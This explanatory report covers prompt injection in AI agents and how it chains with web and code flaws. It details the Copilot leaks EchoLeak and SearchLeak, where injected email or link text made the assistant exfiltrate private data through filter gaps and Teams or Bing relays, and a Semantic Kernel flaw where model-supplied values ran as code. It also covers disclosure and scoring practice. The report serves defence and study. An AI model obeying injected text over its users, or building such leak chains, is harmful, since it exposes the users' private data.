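# Prompt injection combined with conventional software exploits in AI agents, and how such flaws are measured, disclosed and patched

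## Prompt injection, software vulnerabilities and how flaws are reported

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that produces text by predicting what comes next. An attacker puts text into something the model will read, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. In a plain chatbot, this usually produces a wrong or forbidden answer. An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, such as a browser, a command line or an email account, so an injection can make it send messages, copy files or run programs.

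How much harm a prompt injection does often depends on a conventional software vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets someone break a security rule the software is meant to enforce. The agent may pass the attacker's text to a flawed program, or a flawed program may have brought the text to the agent. Security specialists have decades of practice in finding, reporting and repairing conventional vulnerabilities, but parts of that practice don't suit prompt injection because of how a language model handles what it reads.

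### One text for instructions and data

An agent works in a loop. Its software joins the developer's standing instructions and the user's request into a single text, the prompt. The model predicts a continuation, which may be an answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result (such as a web page or the body of an email) to the text, and has the model continue from there. After a few rounds, strangers may have written most of the text.

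Developers can label the parts of this text, and vendors train models to give the developer's part priority. Both measures make a model less likely to follow injected instructions, but neither creates a boundary that stops it from doing so. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, David C explains that a model does not separate data from instructions internally. It only predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. A sentence in a web page and a sentence from the developer go through the same calculation. The model usually treats the page as material to summarise, but sometimes it treats a line in the page as an order. The measured frequency of this failure depends heavily on how hard the testers try to cause it.

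*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, known publicly since September 2022, the attacker is the user. In indirect prompt injection, which researchers described in 2023, the user is the victim. The attacker puts instructions in a web page, document or email, and the agent retrieves them while doing something the user asked for. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring system to approve it. The candidate never needs access to the system. A single poisoned page can also reach every user whose agent reads it.

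Brodt and colleagues usefully distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, though people often use "jailbreaking" for both. Injection puts the attacker's text into the model's input, while jailbreaking overcomes the model's training to refuse. An email assistant routinely sends emails, so it may carry out an injected request to send one without being jailbroken.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

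The name "prompt injection" comes from an analogy with SQL injection. SQL is a language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, so a visitor can change what the query does by typing SQL into the form. The attack is nearly thirty years old and can expose a whole database.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program gives the database a query with blanks in it and supplies the visitor's input separately as values for those blanks. The database has already determined which parts are commands, so it treats anything the visitor types as data. David C dates the peak of SQL injection to around 2010 and says it is now rare in websites, after a decade of breaches pushed developers towards better defaults.

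That fix works because SQL has a formal grammar that separates commands from values. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and a model has no slot where text is guaranteed not to be treated as a command. Better labelling would not remove a further difficulty, which is that people want agents to act on what they read. Someone who tells an assistant to deal with the requests in this morning's email is asking it to take instructions from the email, and the assistant can only use judgement to decide which requests it should carry out.

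David C lists three lines of research: detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritize instructions over anything in the data, and marking the data for the model. He regards all three as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. He is especially wary of filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording a request. He concludes that injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. His argument is based on how current models work, and it doesn't rule out that someone will build a different kind.

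Some researchers have moved the separation outside the model. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) summarises the best-known attempt, CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. CaMeL turns the user's request into a structured plan. A special interpreter then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and enforces rules on where it may go. On AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL solved 77% of tasks with security guarantees, against 84% for an undefended system, though some indirect leaks remain possible. CaMeL is the closest equivalent to a parameterised query and has a similar limitation. The plan has to come from the user's request alone, so the design is poorly suited to an agent that must read a document to find out what to do next.

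David C proposes dropping the SQL comparison and thinking instead of a confused deputy, an older term for a program that has some authority and misuses it on behalf of someone who lacks it. For example, a backup program might be allowed to read every file on a machine. If a user who isn't allowed to open a colleague's files asks the program to copy them into the user's own folder, it does so because it checks its own permissions and not the user's. Programmers can fix this by making the program check the requester's permissions. A language model is a worse deputy because it can't reliably tell who the requester is, so David C calls it "inherently confusable".

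On this view, the designer asks what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, rather than how to keep bad text out. David C recommends enforcing limits with ordinary code, and cites a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it is processing, so an agent reading a stranger's email would have only a stranger's rights. The rule is simple, but it would make an email assistant much less useful, because much of the appeal of such an assistant is that it can read a stranger's message and consult private files to answer it.

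Brodt and colleagues object to the SQL analogy for a different reason, the scale of the damage. They treat SQL injection as confined to the database, whereas prompt injection can reach anything the application has permission to access. This overstates the contrast a little, since David C notes that SQL injection can let an attacker run code as the database server. They argue more convincingly that prompt injection is less predictable. The same malicious SQL gives the same result every time, but an injected instruction may fail nine times and work on the tenth. If a vendor replays an attack after a fix and it fails, that is therefore weaker evidence that the fix works than it would be for SQL injection.

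### Two directions of combination

Injected text can travel towards a software flaw, or a software flaw can deliver injected text. The two call for repairs in different places.

The path from prompt to flaw ends at a sink, the place in a program where data takes effect, such as a code interpreter, a database query or a rendered page. Suppose a company lets its staff ask a sales database questions in plain English. A model writes the SQL, and the application runs it from an account that can read every table. A customer has left a comment containing an instruction to fetch payment records. The model reads the comment while answering a question and writes a valid query for those records. McHugh and colleagues point out that parameterised queries don't prevent this kind of attack. They protect a fixed query from a bad value, but here the model has written the whole query. Limiting the account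 to the sales tables would have stopped the attack, and the developer can do that without solving prompt injection.

A rendered page can also be a sink. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that the web application of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, displayed the model's output without making it safe. A prompt could therefore get the model to write a script that ran in the user's browser and exposed the user's session credentials, which were enough to take over the account. This is cross-site scripting (XSS), a flaw in which an attacker's script runs in someone's browser as though it belonged to the site. The standard defence is to neutralise any code in text before displaying it, whether a person or a model wrote the text.

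A software flaw can also come first and make the prompt injection possible. For example, a company's agent might answer questions from an internal handbook that only the personnel department may edit. The handbook software fails to check permissions on one page, and an outsider adds a paragraph there. Without the agent, the flaw would only let the outsider deface a page, but text that the agent reads could direct it to do anything its tools allow. The developers may also have trusted the handbook more than the open web because outsiders weren't supposed to be able to edit it. The urgent repair in this case is to add the missing permission check.

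The closest real case that Brodt and colleagues examined is Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft Copilot from January 2026. Copilot took part of a web address as a prompt, so a link could carry an attacker's text into the session of anyone who clicked on it. Whether this is a flaw or an abused convenience is debatable. The attack closely resembles cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a long-known web weakness in which a link or page causes a browser to send a request that its user never intended.

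McHugh and colleagues call combinations of prompt injection and conventional exploits "hybrid threats". Their taxonomy classifies attacks along three dimensions: how the malicious text arrives (directly or indirectly), what form the attack takes, and how it spreads. "Hybrid" is one of the forms, alongside image, audio and code injection, and covers combinations with XSS, CSRF and SQL injection. In all their examples, the injected prompt is used to exploit a software flaw. The taxonomy has no separate category for attacks in which a software flaw delivers the prompt. Its categories also overlap, with model-written SQL appearing under both "code injection" and "hybrid".

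The taxonomy is more useful for naming types of attack than as evidence of how well they work. McHugh and colleagues state that hybrid attacks can "systematically" evade traditional controls, but they concede that few studies have measured success rates in the wild. All three authors work for Preamble, which holds a patent on defences against prompt injection, and they recommend those defences in the paper.

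### The promptware study

Brodt and colleagues come closer to a count. Nassi, Schneier and Brodt (2026) posted the first version of the paper on 14 January. The figures that follow are from the version Brodt and colleagues posted on 10 February, which added Feldman as an author. They argue that prompt injection has grown into a kind of malware, which they call promptware. They borrow the kill chain, a model that divides an intrusion into stages so that defenders can interrupt it at any of them.

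Their chain has seven stages:

1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the model's context.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak overcomes the model's restrictions.
3. Reconnaissance: the injected text has the model reveal which tools and data are within reach.
4. Persistence: the text survives beyond one exchange, in the agent's memory or in a store that it consults.
5. Command and control: the agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
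6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, applications or users.
7. Action on objective: the theft, fraud or code execution that the attacker wanted.

According to the abstract, at least 21 of 36 documented attacks passed through four or more stages. The authors coded the attacks by judgement, from published accounts. Their table has a row for each attack and a column for each stage, and each cell contains either a short description of the technique or a dash. An appendix works through two cases. In one, researchers hijacked Google's assistant through a calendar invitation. The invitation counts as initial access, and wording that recast the assistant's role counts as privilege escalation. The invitation stays in the calendar, where the assistant will find it again, and this counts as persistence. Opening the Zoom application is lateral movement, and streaming the victim's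 video is the objective. The attack therefore has five stages, with no reconnaissance and no command and control.

The paper gives no rule for choosing the 36 attacks beyond their prominence, no written criteria for borderline cells, and no sign that a second person coded the table independently. Its counts of attacks with four or more stages also don't quite agree. The introduction gives "at least fifteen", the abstract gives 21, and the rows of the table add up to 22 (13 with four stages and nine with five).

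The total depends more on what counts as persistence. Nearly every attack in the table has entries for initial access, privilege escalation and objective, so reaching four usually takes one more entry. For five of the 22 attacks that reach four, that entry is a weaker form of persistence, in which a malicious message or document sits where the agent may retrieve it later. If an unread email doesn't count as a foothold, the total falls to 17. That is still almost half the sample, so the broad claim that many demonstrated attacks have several steps holds up.

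The trend over time is less certain. The paper lists four or more stages for none of the three attacks from 2023, seven of the 12 from 2024, and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. Agents gained memory and tools over those years, which would make attack chains longer. But many of the entries are demonstrations by researchers, who publish what is new, so the increase may partly reflect which attacks were novel enough to publish.

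The number of stages also doesn't show how often prompt injection was combined with an ordinary software flaw. None of the table's seven columns records such flaws, and the authors exclude conventional exploits such as memory corruption from their definition of promptware. The DeepSeek attack clearly combined prompt injection with a web flaw, but the table lists only three stages for it.

Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) used the same material in an essay for the website Lawfare, which shares the paper's title, *The Promptware Kill Chain*. They reach a practical conclusion close to David C's, that defenders should assume the attacker's text will get in and work on breaking the chain afterwards. The paper's survey of defences suggests that research has been slow to follow this advice. The survey found many measures against the first two stages, three each against command and control and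 lateral movement, and none against reconnaissance.

### From report to advisory

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the customary way to make a software flaw public. The finder reports it privately to the vendor, and publication follows after a fix or an agreed deadline. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled such cases for decades. Its *CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* sets out the roles. The finder discovers the flaw and the reporter notifies the vendor, though these are often the same person. The vendor makes or maintains the product, the deployer must install the fix, and a coordinator helps the others when they need it.

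A researcher who discovers that a document viewer runs code hidden in a file may want to send the vendor a report detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the flaw, but not every vendor has a reporting channel. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and partner bodies in Japan, the Netherlands and the UK published guidance on setting one up. The guidance calls for public policies that explain how researchers may submit, test and track reports (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*).

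If the vendor doesn't answer, or several vendors share the flaw, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. CERT/CC first checks the report and may decline the case, for instance because the flaw is minor or staff are short of time. If it accepts, it contacts the vendor and sets an embargo, a period in which everyone involved keeps the flaw private, usually for 45 days from the first attempt at contact. Meanwhile, the vendor confirms the problem and writes a patch, the researcher can check that the patch works, and other companies that build on the product may receive the patch early. A week or two before publication, CERT/CC circulates a draft notice for comment. On the agreed date, the parties publish advisories that describe the flaw and how to obtain the fix. Deployers then start applying the fix, which can take far longer than all the earlier steps.

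Many AI products run on the vendor's own machines, so the vendor is also the deployer. It can quickly repair a flaw on its own servers, which is called a server-side fix, and customers have nothing to install. This removes the most pressing practical reason to tell customers about the flaw, although they may still want to know whether their data was exposed before the repair.

The flaw normally receives a CVE identifier before publication. CVE is a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability its own identifier, made up of a year and a number, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. CVE Numbering Authorities issue the identifiers, and many large vendors are authorities for their own products. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, such a vendor gets the first opportunity to assign the identifier. CERT/CC steps in if no affected vendor is an authority,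 or if one declines. The vendor thus has an early say in whether its own flaw enters the catalogue, which matters when a vendor disputes that a prompt injection deserves a CVE. After assignment, the record goes to the CVE List, and the US National Vulnerability Database publishes an entry for it.

Most advisories list a CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) identifier beside the CVE. It classifies the type of mistake, regardless of the product. For example, CWE-79 is cross-site scripting and CWE-89 is SQL injection. Prompt injection has its own class, CWE-1427, but *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) also maps it to four older classes: cross-site scripting, SQL injection, command injection and code injection. It does so because a model can pass an attacker's text into a web page, database query, shell command or code interpreter. An exploit that combines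 prompt injection with one of these older flaws may therefore be listed only under the older class, where a search for prompt injection would miss it.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. The score combines how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, whether it needs existing privileges or some action by the victim, and how much it damages the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system. CVSS has no field for a success rate, so it is unclear how to score an injection that works one time in ten.

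The CVE catalogue is under strain. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs it with government money, and that funding nearly lapsed in 2025. O'Flaherty (2026) reports in *CISA's CVE program shake-up* that the programme had published more than 67,000 identifiers for 2026 by mid-September, with AI-assisted research driving much of the growth. CISA has since proposed reforms to the programme's governance, participation, data systems and record quality.

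### The case for full disclosure

Some researchers reject the private stage and publish the details at once, sometimes with working attack code, a practice called full disclosure. Its supporters argue that attackers may already know about the flaw, that users can't protect themselves from something they haven't heard of, and that a vendor facing no publicity may put off the repair indefinitely.

The dispute over disclosure is old. When CERT set out its policy in 2000, Government Technology quoted Russ Cooper, who ran a security mailing list, on the "constant belief" that CERT told only vendors about the flaws it learned of. SecurityFocus, a security company of the time, often published working exploits while attempts to contact the vendor were still under way.

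CERT/CC concedes part of this argument. In its experience, people who find flaws often feel they must go public to make the vendor act when no responsible channel leads to publication. Its 45-day limit therefore applies whether or not a patch exists. But it argues against immediate publication because announcing a problem with no remedy can give attackers the advantage until one arrives. That objection is strong when a patch is a few weeks away, but weaker when the vendor has stopped replying. It is also weaker when the flaw is a susceptibility to prompt injection that the vendor can reduce but not remove, because the wait for a complete fix could be indefinite.

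Private deadlines fall between the two positions. VulnCheck, a security firm that finds and reports flaws itself, has a *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that gives vendors 120 days with no extensions, or seven days if the firm determines that attackers are already using the flaw. VulnCheck refuses to take part in any vendor programme that forbids publication. Researchers who work with CERT/CC also still own their information and may publish it at any time, though CERT/CC has the final decision on its own notices.

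## Microsoft 365 Copilot and the leaks of 2025 and 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the emails, files, internal sites and Teams chats they can open and adding what it finds to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Although only employees can query Copilot, anyone can email an employee, so a stranger's text can end up in the same prompt as the company's confidential documents.

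In 2025 and 2026, researchers found several ways to make Copilot leak those documents. The two best-documented attacks, EchoLeak and SearchLeak, both combined injected text with ordinary web flaws. In both, the data left through a Microsoft service that the victim's browser had permission to contact.

### EchoLeak: from an email to a leak

Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, found EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in January 2025. The attacker emailed an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question that the email seemed relevant to, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions in it. It then put private data into its answer in a form that made the employee's browser send the data to the attacker.

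Aim accurately called the attack "zero-click", but the victim still had to use Copilot, and the search had to retrieve the email. Ravia (2025) reports in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that Copilot retrieved the test email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

The email first had to pass a classifier that Microsoft trained to recognise injected instructions before they reach Copilot. The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI system, so the classifier let it through. Ravia attributes this to a shortage of realistic training examples. More examples would help, but normal office emails also ask people to gather documents.

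The attacker then needed a way to get data out. A web address can carry data because the server records the whole address whenever someone opens it. If Copilot writes a link to the attacker's server with a password at the end, clicking the link sends the attacker the password. Microsoft had anticipated this and made Copilot remove links to outside sites from its answers. However, Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a notation with several ways of writing a link, and the filter missed some of them. At this stage the attack worked if the user clicked the link.

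The filter had the same gap for images, which browsers load automatically, so the attack no longer required the user to click.

The last defence was the content security policy (CSP), a list a website sends to the browser of the hosts from which a page may load images, scripts and other resources. The attacker's server wasn't on Copilot's list, so the browser blocked direct requests to it. But one of the list's roughly thirty image entries covered a Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. The browser requested the image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams forwarded the request to the attacker's server with the private data in the address.

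In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a server to request an address the attacker chooses, typically to reach machines inside a company's network. Here the trusted server acted as a relay to the outside instead.

Any of several repairs would have broken this chain, but some would have stopped more versions of the attack than others. If the Teams service had blocked outside addresses, the image would have failed to load, but the version with a clickable link would still have worked, because Copilot's image rules don't apply to links a user clicks. A filter that recognised every notation would have stopped both versions. Keeping outside email away from Copilot would have stopped the attack at the start, regardless of how the data was to be sent out.

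Customers may have been able to make that last change themselves. Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. But according to the question-and-answer page for Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. The default setting left them exposed, and changing it would have meant losing a useful feature, since employees often want help with external mail.

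Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, suggest a less drastic separation, with software that labels outside text and instructs the model not to obey it. They call this a hard boundary, but labels can't provide one, for the reasons David C gives. Their proposal to control access based on where text came from is more promising, because ordinary code can enforce it.

Ravia coined the term "LLM scope violation" for the central fault, in which text from an untrusted source directs the model to trusted data. He argues that a narrower name than "prompt injection" would help engineers build narrower defences, as "stack overflow" did for one kind of memory flaw. The fault is a case of the confused deputy and wasn't new. Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak was new in having a complete route through four working defences in a major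 product.

### Two scores for one flaw

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5 (high). The record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, includes both sets of ratings, which match on six of the eight metrics.

| Metric | What it measures | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How remote the attacker can be | Network | Network |
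| Attack complexity | Obstacles outside the attacker's control | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | Access the attacker needs beforehand | None | None |
| User interaction | Whether another person must take part | None | None |
| Scope | Whether damage crosses into a component under separate security control | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | Exposure of data | High | High |
| Integrity | Alteration of data | Low | None |
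| Availability | Loss of service | None | None |

The NVD's analysts work for the standards institute NIST, whose *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/18/2025* (2025) lists their reasons. They found it unclear whether a scope change occurs and saw no security boundary that the attack crossed. They also identified no impact on integrity. Under the CVSS formula, switching only scope in the NVD's ratings to "changed" gives 8.6, switching only integrity to "low" gives 8.2, and making both changes gives Microsoft's score of 9.3.

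The NVD's assessment of integrity is better supported, because the demonstration stole data but altered none. Aim claimed in its publicity that Copilot's "data integrity" was completely compromised, but the closest thing to alteration was Copilot's answer, which the attacker partly controlled.

Scope is harder to settle. Copilot read only what the employee could already read, which supports a rating of "unchanged". But the flaw exposed mail and files belonging to other Microsoft services to someone with no account at the company. Microsoft's one-sentence public description doesn't address this. NIST gives the same reason, word for word, for eleven other Microsoft flaws in its comparison, so its rating looks more like a default for descriptions with little detail than a judgement about Copilot.

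### SearchLeak: from a link to a leak

The SearchLeak attack (CVE-2026-42824) started with a link to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that block phishing links were unlikely to stop it. Clicking the link while using Copilot's Enterprise Search could expose a victim's email subjects, security codes, meeting details or file contents. In *SearchLeak*, Taler (2026) describes the three weaknesses that he and his colleagues at the security firm Varonis combined.

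The first was a parameter, text that a web address passes to the page it opens. Enterprise Search used one to receive a search query, but Copilot treated its contents as a prompt and acted on them as soon as the page opened. The attacker's instructions therefore ran in the victim's session, with the victim's permissions, and could tell Copilot what to look for. This was more direct than EchoLeak's email, which had to wait for a suitable question. Treating the parameter strictly as search terms would have stopped the attack at this step.

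The attacker next used a race condition to make the browser send a request. A race condition is a flaw in which the result depends on which of two events happens first. Microsoft had a cleaning step that turned any web code in Copilot's answer into harmless text, but it ran only when the answer was complete. Copilot displayed the answer while still writing it, so the browser loaded an image from the unfinished version, which sent the request before the cleaning step ran. The fix is to clean each piece of the answer before the browser displays it.

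The content security policy still blocked the browser from contacting the attacker's server, so the third weakness was another relay. The policy allowed requests to Bing, whose image search fetches a picture from any address a user supplies. Bing therefore made the request that the browser could not. Image search needs to fetch outside addresses, so the fault lay more in the policy than in Bing. Limiting the policy to hosts that serve only Microsoft's own pictures would have blocked this route.

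Taler is right that this chain needed all three. But as with EchoLeak, breaking the chain does not rule out other attacks. Fixing only the parameter would have left the late cleaning and the relay available to instructions that arrived by another route. Cleaning the answer in time would have protected against images from any host, including hosts that nobody had yet recognised as relays.

Press reports disagreed about SearchLeak's CVSS score. Microsoft gave it 6.5, counting the click as user interaction. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026) put the NVD's score at 7.5, and Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) explained that the NVD had assumed no user interaction. But The Next Web found 6.5 in the NVD entry too. The attack needs a click, so 6.5 is the correct score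 under CVSS. Microsoft also rated the flaw "critical" on its own severity scale, which is separate from CVSS.

### Repairs that customers cannot see

Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025 and withheld the details until Microsoft had dealt with it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 9 April. Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April and the full server-side fix to May. They also refer to "emergency patches", although the work took about four months. Microsoft and Aim published on 11 June, at least 131 days after the report, compared with the 45 days that CERT/CC normally allows.

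Microsoft's advisory of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), describes the SearchLeak flaw as already fully mitigated. Varonis's findings became public on 15 June. Neither Microsoft nor Taler says when the flaw was reported, so outsiders can't tell how long the repair took.

Both fixes were server-side, so every customer got them without having to schedule an update, and attackers who read the published details had no unpatched machines to look for. By contrast, GCVE (2026) lists a Copilot flaw from March 2026, CVE-2026-26133, that affected older versions of the Android app, which the phone's owner has to update.

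The disadvantage is that customers have to take the repair on trust. EchoLeak's record is tagged "exclusively hosted service" and lists no affected version, so customers have no version number to check. Microsoft said it issued a CVE for SearchLeak "to provide further transparency", and not all AI vendors do this for hosted products. But the advisory describes the flaw in one sentence and doesn't mention the parameter, the late cleaning or Bing. Customers learned those details from Varonis.

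Microsoft classified EchoLeak as general injection (CWE-74) and SearchLeak as command injection (CWE-77). It did not use the classes for prompt injection or server-side request forgery, so anyone counting either kind of flaw by its CWE number would miss both attacks.

No attacker is known to have used either chain. According to Aim Labs, Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak affected no customers, and CISA had recorded no exploitation three days after publication. Microsoft marked SearchLeak as not exploited, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* found no reports of active attacks. The one contrary source is an entry in the OECD's incident database, *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data*. Its AI-generated text treats the harm as having happened, but it cites no victim and seems to describe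 the researchers' demonstration as an attack.

The evidence for the claim that these flaws were not exploited comes mostly from Microsoft, because the decisive traces are on its servers. EchoLeak's email included an instruction to Copilot not to cite it as a source, and in SearchLeak the victim's browser contacted only Microsoft hosts. Customers can still check for some signs of an attack. ThaiCERT advises administrators to look for Copilot Search links with unusual parameters and abnormal connections to Bing's image service.

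### Does the same pattern return after each fix?

The Next Web describes SearchLeak as repeating a pattern seen in EchoLeak and Reprompt. Reprompt was an attack on the consumer version of Copilot that delivered a prompt through a link. Two other disclosures belong to the same series.

Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Ars Technica covered the disclosure on 14 January in *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026). Copilot had a safeguard to keep private data out of web requests, but Taler (2026) found in *Reprompt* that it applied only to the first request, not to a repeat of it. The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions, and the leak continued after the victim closed the chat. Copilot made the requests itself, so the attack needed neither an image nor a relay.

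Johann Rehberger, who found the DeepSeek flaw, reported CVE-2026-24299 in October 2025. His account, Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, describes a new feature that let Microsoft 365 Copilot display web code inside a chat. Microsoft's filter removed images but missed other resources that a page can load, and the content security policy was less strict for one of them. In his demonstration, Copilot found and leaked an email after the victim opened a shared Word document and typed a greeting. A related flaw let a document plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, where they affected later conversations.

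Microsoft fixed the memory flaw in December and the main leak on 5 March 2026, 140 days after the report. GCVE (2026) dates the CVE to 19 March. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) gives a score of only 5.3, because the attack is rated as highly complex and as requiring some action by the user. EchoLeak, which exposed much the same data, scored 9.3.

CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) became public in August 2026. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data*, Varonis identified it in December 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 18 August. The flaw could make Copilot read email from a user's connected account and send the contents to an attacker. In one version, a web page that Copilot was summarising planted instructions in Copilot's persistent memory.

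| Attack | Way in | Way out | Found or reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Image, relayed by Teams | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| Reprompt | Link | Copilot's own web requests | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| CVE-2026-24299 | Shared document | Resource in a web display | October 2025 | March 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Link | Image, relayed by Bing | Not public | By 4 June 2026 |
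| CoSnitch | Link or web page | Request to attacker's server | December 2025 | August 2026 |

For much of this period Copilot had several leaks at once, and researchers found them at different times. The repair dates alone give a different impression, that researchers found each leak after Microsoft had fixed the last. But Rehberger reported his leak while Reprompt was still unpatched, and Varonis found CoSnitch while both leaks were unpatched. The accounts of Reprompt, CVE-2026-24299 and SearchLeak also don't describe anyone defeating the repair for an earlier attack.

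Two specific weaknesses did reappear in new places. When Varonis disclosed Reprompt, it said the attack didn't affect enterprise customers. Yet Enterprise Search had the same kind of parameter, and Taler writes that the team was surprised that the technique worked there. The reappearance of the relay is more telling, because the policy that Ravia published in 2025 already listed Bing alongside Teams. After EchoLeak, Microsoft had reason to check every host on that list for services that fetch outside addresses. It either didn't do so or missed Bing's image search.

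Part of the explanation may be that "Copilot" is the name of many products, which Rehberger, on Embrace The Red, numbers at over 80. He found that the content security policy varied by host application, and that the policies' lists included test environments and what appeared to be individual employees' entries. Fixing one product or list may therefore leave the others unchanged.

It is true at the broadest level that such leaks recur, but this is not very informative. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. An assistant that reads company mail has the first two by design, so any new way to send data out creates a leak. In 2023, Rehberger reported a leak through images in Microsoft's Bing Chat. Other Copilot flaws may fit the pattern. GCVE lists one from October 2025 with a score of 9.3 (CVE-2025-59252),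 and STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26164* (2026) covers one from May 2026 with a score of 7.5. The one-sentence descriptions of these two flaws resemble SearchLeak's but don't explain how the data got out, so they don't show whether the flaws fit.

Rehberger considers the route by which data leaves the only part of the trifecta that Microsoft can realistically control. He notes that Google's and OpenAI's assistants automatically open a URL only if it is already in a public search index. A URL that an attacker has just made the model build from someone's private data would not be in that index. He believes Copilot had no such check when he wrote in 2026, and warns that small amounts of data can still leak even with the check in place.

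## Semantic Kernel and injected text that runs as code

In the Copilot leaks, injected text ended up in an answer or a web request, which exposed the victim's data. If an agent instead passes the text to something that runs code, the attacker may gain control of a machine, which is called remote code execution (RCE). In 2026 researchers disclosed several ways to do this through agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to connect a language model to other software.

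An agent framework turns the model's request for a tool into a call to a program function. The developer registers functions, each with a name, a description and a list of parameters, and the framework gives these details to the model. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model replies with a structured request that names the search function and gives "Paris" as the city. The framework then calls the function with that value. Because the model chooses among the registered functions and supplies their values, an attacker whose text reaches the model can influence both choices.

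One mistake in a framework can expose the many applications built on it. In a 7 May post, Microsoft (2026) described two such mistakes that its researchers had found in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported an exploit chain in another of its tools, AutoGen Studio.

### A city name that ran as code

The first flaw, CVE-2026-26030, was in the Python edition of Semantic Kernel. To demonstrate it, the researchers built an agent that finds hotels. Its search function filtered the records by city, then ranked the rest by how closely they matched the request. The framework built the filter by pasting the city value supplied by the model into a line of Python and passing that line to an evaluator, a function that runs text as code. If the value contained Python, it could change what the line did. The researchers used a single prompt to open the calculator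 on the machine running the agent, a common and harmless way to show that an attacker could have run something else.

This is the same mistake that causes SQL injection, except that the text comes from a model instead of a web form and runs as code in a general programming language instead of a query language.

The framework's developers had foreseen the danger and added three safeguards. The line had to be a single expression of a permitted type, it could not contain any name on a blocklist of dangerous operations, and it ran without Python's built-in functions. The researchers got past all three. The first safeguard checked only the outer form of the expression, the blocklist was incomplete, and Python code can reach the same abilities without starting from the built-in functions.

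An attack was possible only if the attacker could influence the agent's input and the agent used the search plugin with its default filter and the in-memory vector store, which keeps the searchable records in the program's working memory. Versions before 1.39.4 were vulnerable.

The fix put a stricter check in front of the evaluator. A filter may now contain only listed kinds of expression, such as comparisons, arithmetic and fixed values. It may call only listed functions and refer by name only to the record it is filtering. A blocklist of dangerous attributes remains as a fourth layer. The new check rejects expressions that its developers didn't anticipate, which the old one let through. But none of the four layers separates the city value from the code, as a parameterised query would. For a plain match on a city, the framework could compare two values directly without calling an evaluator.

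The official notices described the risk more narrowly than the May post. MITRE's CVE record, *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), appeared on 19 February, when the fixed version was already available. Microsoft's advisory, *GitHub* (2026), titled after the service that issued the CVE, followed on 10 March. Neither mentions prompt injection. The advisory describes an application that lets its users submit filter strings, so a developer whose users could only chat with an agent might reasonably have thought the flaw irrelevant until the May post showed that chat access was enough to exploit it.

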